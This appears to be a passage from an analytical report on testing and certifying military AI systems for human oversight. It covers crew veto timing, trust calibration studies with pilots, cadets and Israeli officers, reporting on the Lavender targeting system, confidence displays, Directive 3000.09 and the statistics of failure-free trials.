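If response times roughly follow a bell curve, about 28% of vetoes would arrive in time. An alert that cut noticing time from four seconds to one would lower the average response to 8.5 seconds, which is below the limit, but about 28% of vetoes would still be late. For 95% to arrive in time, the average would have to fall to about 5.8 seconds. It would probably have to be lower still, because response times usually include a few very slow ones that a bell curve underestimates.

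Small tests provide little evidence about rare delays. If all 30 responses in a trial are on time, the true rate of late responses could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs with no late responses. Simulators make that many runs practical, but stress and a poor radio link may slow crews down in the field.

A programme whose robot fails the test could make the robot wait longer or warn the crew earlier, or it could change what happens when nobody responds. If the robot held fire unless the crew approved the shot, a slow response would mean a missed target instead of a wrongful engagement. That trade-off makes sense for a ground robot hunting infantry, but often not for a ship under missile attack.

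### The 13 concepts in the Pentagon's framework

Timing is one of many things that can go wrong between a person and a machine. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, tried to cover the others in a framework for testing human-systems integration. It announced the framework in May 2024, together with frameworks for testing AI models, systems integration and operational use (CDAO, 2024).

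The framework groups 13 concepts by the stages of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) later adopted the list and recommended an action for each concept:

| Stage | Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
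| Observe and orient | Mental models | Check whether users can predict the system's behaviour |
| | Boundary awareness | Check whether users know the system's limits |
| | Situation awareness | Measure it by more than users' own reports |
| | Objectivity of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what users need |
| | Utility of information | Test whether it helps users complete their tasks |
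| | Interpretability of information | Test whether users understand it when their workload spikes |
| | Explainable AI | Measure how explanations affect decisions and mission results |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Compare users' trust with the system's performance in each condition |
| | Emergence | Let people and machines interact freely, and follow up on unexpected behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
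| Act | Function allocation | Review which tasks the programme has given to people and which to the machine |
| | Usability | Test each subsystem, then the whole |
| | Training quality | Assess it on typical users, not engineers or hand-picked crews |

The list works well as a check for gaps. A programme that had only given its gunners the NASA workload questionnaire would see that it had not asked whether they knew about the smoke. The list is less useful as a set of tests, because CDAO found no ready-made measures for explainable AI or emergence, and several other concepts need new survey scales. The framework also treats trust as calibrated when reliance matches the system's performance. That definition mixes an attitude (trust) with a behaviour (reliance) and leaves out how well the operator would perform without the system.

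CDAO wrote the framework as non-binding guidance, and it still has official standing in 2026. The February 2025 guidebook includes its 13 concepts, the framework's page was on CDAO's website in July 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since December 9, 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets binding procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

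The offices behind these documents have changed much since then. CDAO (2025) announced that the deputy secretary, to whom it had reported directly, had moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering on August 14, 2025. Some analysts feared the move would sideline its work, but its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, presented it in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) as a way to deliver AI faster. That push for speed gives programmes little reason to spend weeks on 13 concepts that nobody requires them to cover, though it doesn't prove that interface testing has suffered. Outside pressure to cover the concepts has also weakened. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that after large staff cuts in 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office had more work than its remaining staff could handle and lacked the expertise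 to oversee some programmes.

### Two experiments with pilots

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested the common assumption among designers that a screen showing more about a machine will improve trust in it. They recruited 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators did four tasks at once, including tuning radios and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When it was too high, the software either suggested automating a task (a voluntary handover) or took the task over without asking (a forced handover). In half the runs, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. Every aviator completed four ten-minute runs, one with and one without the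 panel for each type of handover.

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Increase in pupil size | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
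| Trust in the software's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload and that voluntary handovers improved comprehension and trust. They recommend hiding the panel by default and asking for the pilot's consent before each handover.

The case for consent is the stronger of the two. The aviators' comprehension was clearly better when handovers were voluntary, with or without the panel. Part of the difference may be memory, since one question asked which jobs the software had recently automated, and people tend to remember changes they made themselves. Rated trust rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Consent also takes time, which a crew with ten seconds to stop a shot may not have.

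The averages give much less support for hiding the panel. Self-rated workload hardly changed, and the aviators' pupils widened less with the panel, which usually indicates less effort. The study's summary reports better projection without the panel, but the average scores show the reverse by a wide margin. The workload finding comes from an analysis that combined ten measures, so it may reflect a pattern not visible in the separate averages. Until this conflict is resolved, a programme should not use this result to justify removing information from a cockpit.

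The experiment also could not show whether the panel helps pilots tell good automation from bad. The software's performance stayed at about 80% throughout (85% on one job), so the pilots had no change in reliability to notice. The panel explained when the software would take over a job, but not how well it would do that job.

A fighter pilot whose autopilot flies the aircraft through a dogfight can manage weapons and other aircraft, but has to keep checking that the autopilot is flying safely. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Patrick Highland at the University of Iowa looked for signs of trust in live flight. The candidate signs were how often pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working. Highland left it to later research to determine whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too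 high or too low.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) went on to test a new system meant to calibrate how pilots divide their attention. Participants flew live air-combat manoeuvres in which autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, while working on other tasks from the same combat scenario. They did this with and without the system, and the researchers recorded their eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

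Together, these results are more encouraging than a rise in trust alone, and a real aircraft puts the body under stresses that a desktop simulation does not. But pilots would also do more of their other work, with less effort, if the system had led them to neglect an autopilot that needed watching. To rule that out, a programme would have to run the takeover test in the same cockpit and check that pilots with the attention system catch an autopilot error at least as quickly as pilots without it.

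### Showing how sure the machine is

Many AI systems can attach a confidence figure to each output, such as "60%" beside a box around a detected object. Unlike an overall error rate, this figure could give an operator a reason to accept one box and doubt the next. Explaining the machine's reasoning is a different remedy, which Israeli experiments on targeting have tested.

The best-known evidence is an experiment with 30 flight instructors that John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006. Each instructor flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls, judged the aid's accuracy better and were more willing to reverse an initial response that was not working.

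Better calibration does not always improve decisions. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. Confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust the model, but did not make their final answers more accurate. A warning that the machine is unsure helps only someone who can do better than the machine in that case. The instructors could feel how the aircraft was responding, whereas people guessing incomes had little to add to the model's prediction.

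All of this assumes that the stated confidence is right. Suppose the crew of the armed robot are right 80% of the time by eye, so they accept a box only when its stated confidence is above 80%. The robot is still right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% in smoke, with half of the cases in each.

| Confidence shown in daylight | Confidence shown in smoke | What the crew do | Right overall | Calibration error |
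|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | Accept boxes in daylight, judge by eye in smoke | 87.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | Accept every box | 77.5% | 15 points |
| 70% | 60% | Judge everything by eye | 80% | 12.5 points |
| 77.5% | 77.5% | Judge everything by eye | 80% | 0 |

The last column uses a standard measure, expected calibration error. Testers group the outputs by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to how many outputs each group contains:

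expected calibration error = Σ (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

A display that is overconfident in smoke does the most damage, because it leads a careful crew to accept every box and do worse than they would alone. The display that always shows 77.5% has a perfect calibration score but doesn't help the crew. A certifier who sees only the calibration error would rate it as highly as the display in the first row, so testers should compare confidence with accuracy separately for daylight, smoke and every other condition in which the robot may operate.

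In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that when an AI's stated confidence was badly calibrated, people relied on it less appropriately, made worse decisions and had difficulty detecting the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the confidence was. This helped them recognise miscalibration, but they then rejected too much of the AI's good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. The participants were not soldiers, but a gunner with seconds to decide has even less opportunity to check the AI's stated confidence. A warning label is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the confidence before the system reaches its users.

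Even a corrected confidence figure is reliable only in conditions like those in which engineers checked it. A classifier trained on desert images can label a snow-covered rock with 95% confidence, because its score reflects how well the shape fits the categories it was trained on, and none of its training images contained snow. A separate check should therefore warn the crew when the robot is outside its limits, such as by comparing the weather and the camera image with the conditions in the test record. Testers can examine that check in the same way as the veto, by driving the robot into snow and timing how long the crew take to stop accepting its boxes.

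## Whether military users trust machines too much or too little

A programme has to know whether its users trust the machine too much or too little, because a gunner who accepts every box the machine draws around a possible target needs different help from one who ignores the boxes. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when the machine does better than the person.

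### Two opposite predictions

Most writing on military AI predicts automation bias. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US campaign group, argues that short decision times and fast machines lead supervisors to approve what the machine proposes without scrutiny. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

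Laboratory research gives this view some support. Automation bias causes errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, improving the robot's classifier makes its remaining mistakes harder for the crew to catch.

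The argument that military users trust machines too little starts from evidence that people grow warier of machines as the stakes rise, and the stakes of a strike are very high. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating the prediction of automation bias until it became close to conventional wisdom, mostly without testing it on targeting decisions.

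### The Israeli experiments

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran such a test with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. They published it as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real Israeli targeting aid for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve hypothetical strikes, some using intelligence attributed to the AI system and others using intelligence attributed to human analysts.

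Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The researchers found no automation bias. The gap between the human and AI groups disappeared when participants received more detail about the basis of a recommendation. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the second experiment provided this detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. The same reader notes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, though none of these traits makes a target more likely to be genuine.

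This study is much better evidence about targeting than experiments with members of the public, because it used two thousand military participants and a realistic replica. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations. His account gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and a small preference for human analysts would matter much less to a programme than a large one.

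A larger difficulty is that the experiments measured trust in the machine relative to trust in a person. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 80% of those that software recommends. The officers show aversion to the software, but if half of its recommendations are bad, they still rely on it too much.

Whether a preference for human analysts is a mistake also depends on how good the analysts are. If they make fewer errors than the software, officers who approve fewer of the software's strikes are well calibrated. If only the second experiment included the source data, the effect of explanations is inferred by comparing two experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

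### Approvals in about 20 seconds

Press reports from Gaza describe the opposite behaviour. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. In the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one officer says he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. By this account, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone.

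*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cites sources who said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the war's early weeks and that an internal assessment found about one identification in ten to be wrong. Nobody outside the army has audited that error rate. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams, described a common mistake to Abraham: a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the system followed the phone. The check that a target was male would catch a phone passed to a wife or daughter but miss all of those cases, so spending a full minute on it would have helped little.

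The Israeli army disputes this picture. In June 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed did not by itself make someone a lawful target. A separate system, Habsora (known in English as the Gospel), proposes targets, which the army said analysts must investigate and an authorised officer must approve. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that the army's stated goal for Habsora is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a human analyst's. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute how officers used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

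Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds them partly compatible, since both describe a machine doing the initial analysis and a human approving the result. They differ on how much analysis took place between those steps. Timestamped approval logs, records of the evidence each officer opened and the number of refusals would settle much of this. Without them, the 20-second figure rests on testimony from people who did the work, which shows that some officers barely checked but is too narrow to establish how common that was.

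### How both findings can be true

An officer in an experiment decides about a few imaginary strikes, knows that researchers are watching and loses nothing by refusing, whereas officers in Gaza had a queue of names to check. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each it would take almost 6,200 hours, so careful checks would have required 30 times the staff time or a much shorter list.

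Commanders also wanted a long list of targets, a demand that participants in experiments do not face. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical essay, cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in which the prime minister heard two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it had not struck 5,000. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

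Collateral damage made participants in the experiments most wary of the machine, but it may have carried less weight in the strike rooms because commanders had already set limits for it. The NZ Herald reports that the human rights group Breaking the Silence, drawing on soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 civilians for one low-ranking Hamas member. The army says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. An officer working under a fixed limit has to judge whether a strike falls below it, which is easier than judging whether the strike is worth the deaths.

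Aversion also requires people to know that a machine is involved. Participants in the experiments were told where the intelligence came from. If a real strike file merges software output with an analyst's notes, the approving officer has no reason to discount the software's part.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be obedience. The officers who spoke to Abraham knew that the system made mistakes. If their commanders had decided that one error in ten was acceptable, an officer who distrusted Lavender could still be following policy by approving its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, placing the fault with the organisation when its standing procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers to be more sceptical would do little to correct such procedures.

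Shereshevsky's greater worry is that AI could lead armies to cause far more destruction, even if every officer's trust were perfectly calibrated and every target correctly assessed. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces without requiring them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them all. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. He acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that armies in a bitter urban war might pursue widespread targeting without AI.

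### Knowledge, training and reliance

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had earlier tested whether knowledge of AI explains why some people trust machines too much and others too little. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. The survey is better evidence about beginners than about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly. It also dates from 2022, before AI chatbots were part of daily life.

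In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in harder rounds, to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

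| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, by questionnaire (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted for differences between people) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers about trust, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to adopt wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the part about AI, because after controlling for group, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would adopt wrong advice. Skill at the task may also explain the gap between the groups. The public scored barely above chance in practice, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice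 scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Timing and nationality could also have contributed, since the groups answered three years apart and the public came from nine countries.

The study reports algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's, far more than automation bias. Those figures are probably much too high. About half of the cadets' 516 easier trials with AI advice, or 258, should have offered correct advice. The study counts 229 refusals to follow correct advice, which would mean that cadets refused it nearly 90% of the time. Most cadets could identify the aircraft unaided, so in many of those 229 cases they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The experiment therefore cannot show that aversion is more common than automation bias.

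Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as sensible attention to evidence. In the experiment, the description did not help cadets judge the advice, which was equally likely to be right under either label. In the field, such a description would be only as reliable as the testing behind it, so a careless certifier could mislead even users who pay attention to evidence.

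Testers should judge a decision time against what the user has to check. The cadets' ten seconds is enough to compare a wing with a diagram when the evidence is on the screen, but the reported 20 seconds is too short for an officer to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group and whether he still carries his own phone.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed the attitudes of more senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. A Brookings article on the survey describes nine features, covering how a military uses a system, with what results and under what oversight. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers' trust in AI for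 strategic decisions depended on a specific combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, rather than on simply favouring or rejecting AI.

Reporting on one of Lushenko's talks, the blog Higher Education Whisperer (2024) said that officers in his survey were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and trusted lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. The need to protect troops is a good reason to want a weapon that works, but it is not evidence that a particular weapon works. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) also warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust, which fits the testimony from Gaza.

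Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also surveyed cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), and questioned the common assumption that young soldiers will trust AI because they grew up with it. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Similarly, West Point cadets in 2025 were more excited about AI than the public and also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people.

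### Trusting a machine that shares your priorities

Some decisions have no single right answer, which makes trust harder to calibrate. Two competent medics with one stretcher may disagree about whether to evacuate the most badly wounded soldier or the one most likely to survive. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created its In the Moment programme for such decisions. British trials in October 2025 used the programme's methods to study whether medics delegate more readily to a decision-maker who shares their priorities.

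It is reasonable for medics who hand over triage to look for a program that shares their priorities, because they want patients treated in an order they could defend. But a program can share those priorities and still assess injuries poorly. Suppose one program ranks casualties by severity, as the medic would, but misjudges internal bleeding in 30 cases out of 100. Another ranks them by chance of survival and misjudges it in five. A medic who sees only the ranking rules may choose the first program and get a worse result by the medic's own standard, because the program cannot put the worst injuries first if it fails to recognise them.

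Testers could separate the effect of shared priorities from that of accuracy by giving medics accurate and inaccurate versions of both a like-minded program and one with different priorities. Medics with calibrated trust should delegate much less to the like-minded program when it is inaccurate. If they delegate to both versions of it equally often, the similarity is keeping them from noticing its errors. Medics can recognise a familiar rule after one or two decisions, so they would also need to see enough past cases with known outcomes to notice the difference in accuracy.

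### Which way each condition pushes, and what explanations add

Users seem most likely to over-rely on a machine when it has nearly always been right, targets arrive faster than people can check them, and commanders reward approvals. They seem most likely to refuse its advice when they face one grave decision at a time, know that the advice came from a machine, and can say no without penalty. The evidence on over-reliance comes mainly from civilian laboratories and wartime testimony, and the evidence on refusal mainly from studies of hypothetical strikes. Neither shows how these conditions combine, so a programme whose users will face a long queue of grave decisions has to test that situation directly.

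Explanations appeal to designers because they might correct both too little trust and too much, by giving a doubtful user reasons to accept a recommendation and a trusting user reasons to refuse one. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that explanations reduced aversion to AI and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. The gap between AI and human sources disappeared with explanations, which supports the conclusion about aversion but cannot show that users evaluated more thoughtfully, because a persuasive explanation of a bad target would close the gap just as well.

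Medical research has found that explanations can either mislead people or help them judge a machine's advice. In an experiment with pictures of skin conditions that Digital Health Insights describes, a language model's explanations often made people more confident in its wrong answers, even when the explanations were deliberately poor. Trained clinicians were much less easily misled and were more likely to use the explanations to question their own decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that experts inspecting factory products and medical images performed better with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. A heatmap directs experts to evidence they can judge for themselves, whereas a fluent written explanation may only repeat the machine's conclusion.

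A test must deliberately include wrong recommendations to show whether explanations improve officers' judgement or just persuade them to accept the machine's advice. In this hypothetical test, officers see 100 justified strike recommendations and 100 unjustified ones, first without explanations and then with one of two kinds. The last column gives d′, a signal-detection measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

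| | Justified strikes approved | Unjustified strikes approved | All strikes approved | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 40 | 110 | 130 | 0.78 |
| Explanation that persuades | 85 | 60 | 145 | 125 | 0.78 |
| Explanation that informs | 85 | 25 | 110 | 160 | 1.71 |

The persuasive explanation leads to 20 more unjustified strikes, while the informative one prevents 15. In a study that counted only approvals, the persuasive explanation would appear to overcome aversion and the informative one would appear to have no effect. Reporting both the share of wrong advice that officers accept and the share of right advice that they reject shows the difference.

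Testers could add a third version in which the explanation belongs to a different target. Officers who read explanations should notice that the evidence does not fit and refuse more often. If approvals rise as much as they do with a genuine explanation, officers are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. If approvals do not change at all, officers may be ignoring the text. The Australian Army Research Centre ran simulations in which participants had to decide whether to shoot, recorded both what they did and what they said, and concluded that people may not consider a machine's information at all.

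The test should run at the pace of real work, with a queue of targets and a commander asking for more, because an explanation that takes 40 seconds to read cannot help an operator who has 20 seconds to decide.

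## What certifiers rely on and how their confidence can be checked

An officer with 20 seconds to approve a strike cannot test the software that proposed it, so they depend on whoever approved that software for use. Certifiers have weeks or months to decide, but they usually judge from documents, many of which come from people who want the software approved.

### From claim to decision

Suppose a safety board has to decide whether Army crews may use the armed robot. The request begins by stating what the robot will do and under what conditions. Running version 4.2 of its software, it will mark armed figures for a gunner to approve, only in daylight and dry weather and within 500 metres. These limits matter because nobody could test a claim that the robot is trustworthy in general.

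The developer then submits an assurance case, which Tate defines as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Safety and cybersecurity engineers write such cases routinely. In Tate's scheme the case has to show that the system does its job, that it avoids doing harm, and that the people it works with will use it correctly. For the robot, the claims and evidence might be these:

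| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of boxes are right | 950 of 1,000 were right on the test range | At least about 94% are right |
| The robot fires without approval less than once in 1,000 engagements | It never did so in 3,000 trials | Less than about once in 1,000 |
| At least 90% of crews stop relying on the boxes when smoke drifts in | 27 of 30 crews stopped | At least about 76% of crews stop |

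The board should treat the claim about crews as unproven. The observed rate of 90% (27 out of 30) is high enough to look like a pass, but 30 crews are too few to rule out a much lower true rate.

The case also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. If the robot was tested on actors standing in the open, someone has to explain why it would do as well against people crouching in doorways. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence give only the appearance of assurance without a sound argument connecting them. They reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that this argument is the weakest part of the case for agentic systems, though developers can still support narrower claims, such as one about a bounded mission.

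Some risk remains that the evidence does not cover. Nobody has tested the robot under jamming, and perhaps a quarter of crews would keep trusting it in smoke. The board can attach conditions to its approval: crews must switch the boxes off when a smoke sensor trips, units must report every wrong box, and the approval lapses after a year or when the software changes. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions of this kind, with a named owner for any uncertainty that testing cannot remove.

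Somebody outside the test organisation usually makes the approval decision, weighing this evidence against operational need, cost and schedule. An official may reasonably approve a doubtful system because the troops have nothing better. An approval therefore doesn't reliably show how confident the official was, so a board that wants to check its judgement later has to record its confidence separately.

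Each decision needs its own case, because letting the robot onto a test range takes different evidence from sending it to a unit. The right evidence also depends on the audience. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. A video of a general standing beside the robot would be equally irrelevant to the board.

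### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

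The robot in the example is semi-autonomous because the gunner approves each target. If it fired after ten seconds unless the crew vetoed the shot, it would be autonomous and would normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some human-supervised weapons from this approval, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles.

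The reviewers expect proof of a rigorous engineering process that keeps unintended engagements rare and limits the harm they do. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the test rules, programmes must test hardware and software realistically, look for unexpected behaviour, check resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. After the first operational tests, they must check that each change has not degraded critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of that state. The armed service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to detect changes in the design or environment that call for more testing.

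Monitoring is a likely weak point. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Still, a certifier who makes approval conditional on monitoring should first find out who will do it.

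The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June 5, 2026, or until early September, to update the directive, and requires it to review the new version every year. The department had not released an update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and there was still no sign of one in early December. Until it appears, the 2023 text is the one to work from.

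In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which is separate from the directive, to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would move people from approving actions to supervising them. The department's research chief, Emil Michael, called in November for "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. The two statements are compatible only if monitoring counts as judgement, which depends on whether the monitor has time to intervene.

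Outsiders cannot see how well the reviews work. A spokesperson said the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers' past judgements were right.

### Approving one task at a time

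Under task-based certification, a board approves a system for particular tasks and widens the approval as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense compares this to how people gain qualifications during training. A student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and later qualifies to carry passengers or fly in cloud. Similarly, a robot might first get a licence to drive on closed roads, then to mark targets in daylight, and much later to mark them in smoke.

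The department suggests basing the pass mark on the standards that human operators already have to meet. This works for gunnery, where crews are scored against a qualifying mark, but less well for tasks that no human does in the same way, such as watching six cameras at once. The department accepts that relevant human standards may not exist.

The main gain is that units can use the parts that work without waiting for the rest. The department also expects testers to find design flaws earlier, development to cost less, and officials to have a clearer basis for choosing between bids. A board can withhold approval for an ethically difficult task while allowing the others, and can add tasks as threats change. Showing people what the system can do should make them more willing to work with it and help them match their trust to each task.

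However, realistic scenarios and good measures take time to design, and testing needs simulators, ranges and experts. Judging a complex decision is partly subjective, so two examiners may disagree about the same run. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, which some systems don't need to do.

The comparison with human trainees has another weakness. A driving examiner can pass somebody after 40 minutes because the examiner can safely assume that a person who recognises a cyclist in sunshine will also recognise one in drizzle or in a costume. A machine may not, so its test has to cover conditions that a human's can skip. A machine's licence should also name the software version.

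### What 300 successes in a row prove

Certifiers often want to know that something dreadful almost never happens, and the usual evidence is a run of trials in which it did not happen. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

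| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 trials without a failure, a certifier can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. The rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many.

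Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740. The board should decide before testing starts whether to allow one failure or none, because a team that extends the test only after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

Good systems can fail such a test too. A robot that fails once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, but only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the board would reject it about one time in four.

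All of this assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each run 30 times in a simulator, and the robot nearly always does the same thing when a scenario repeats. The board then has closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

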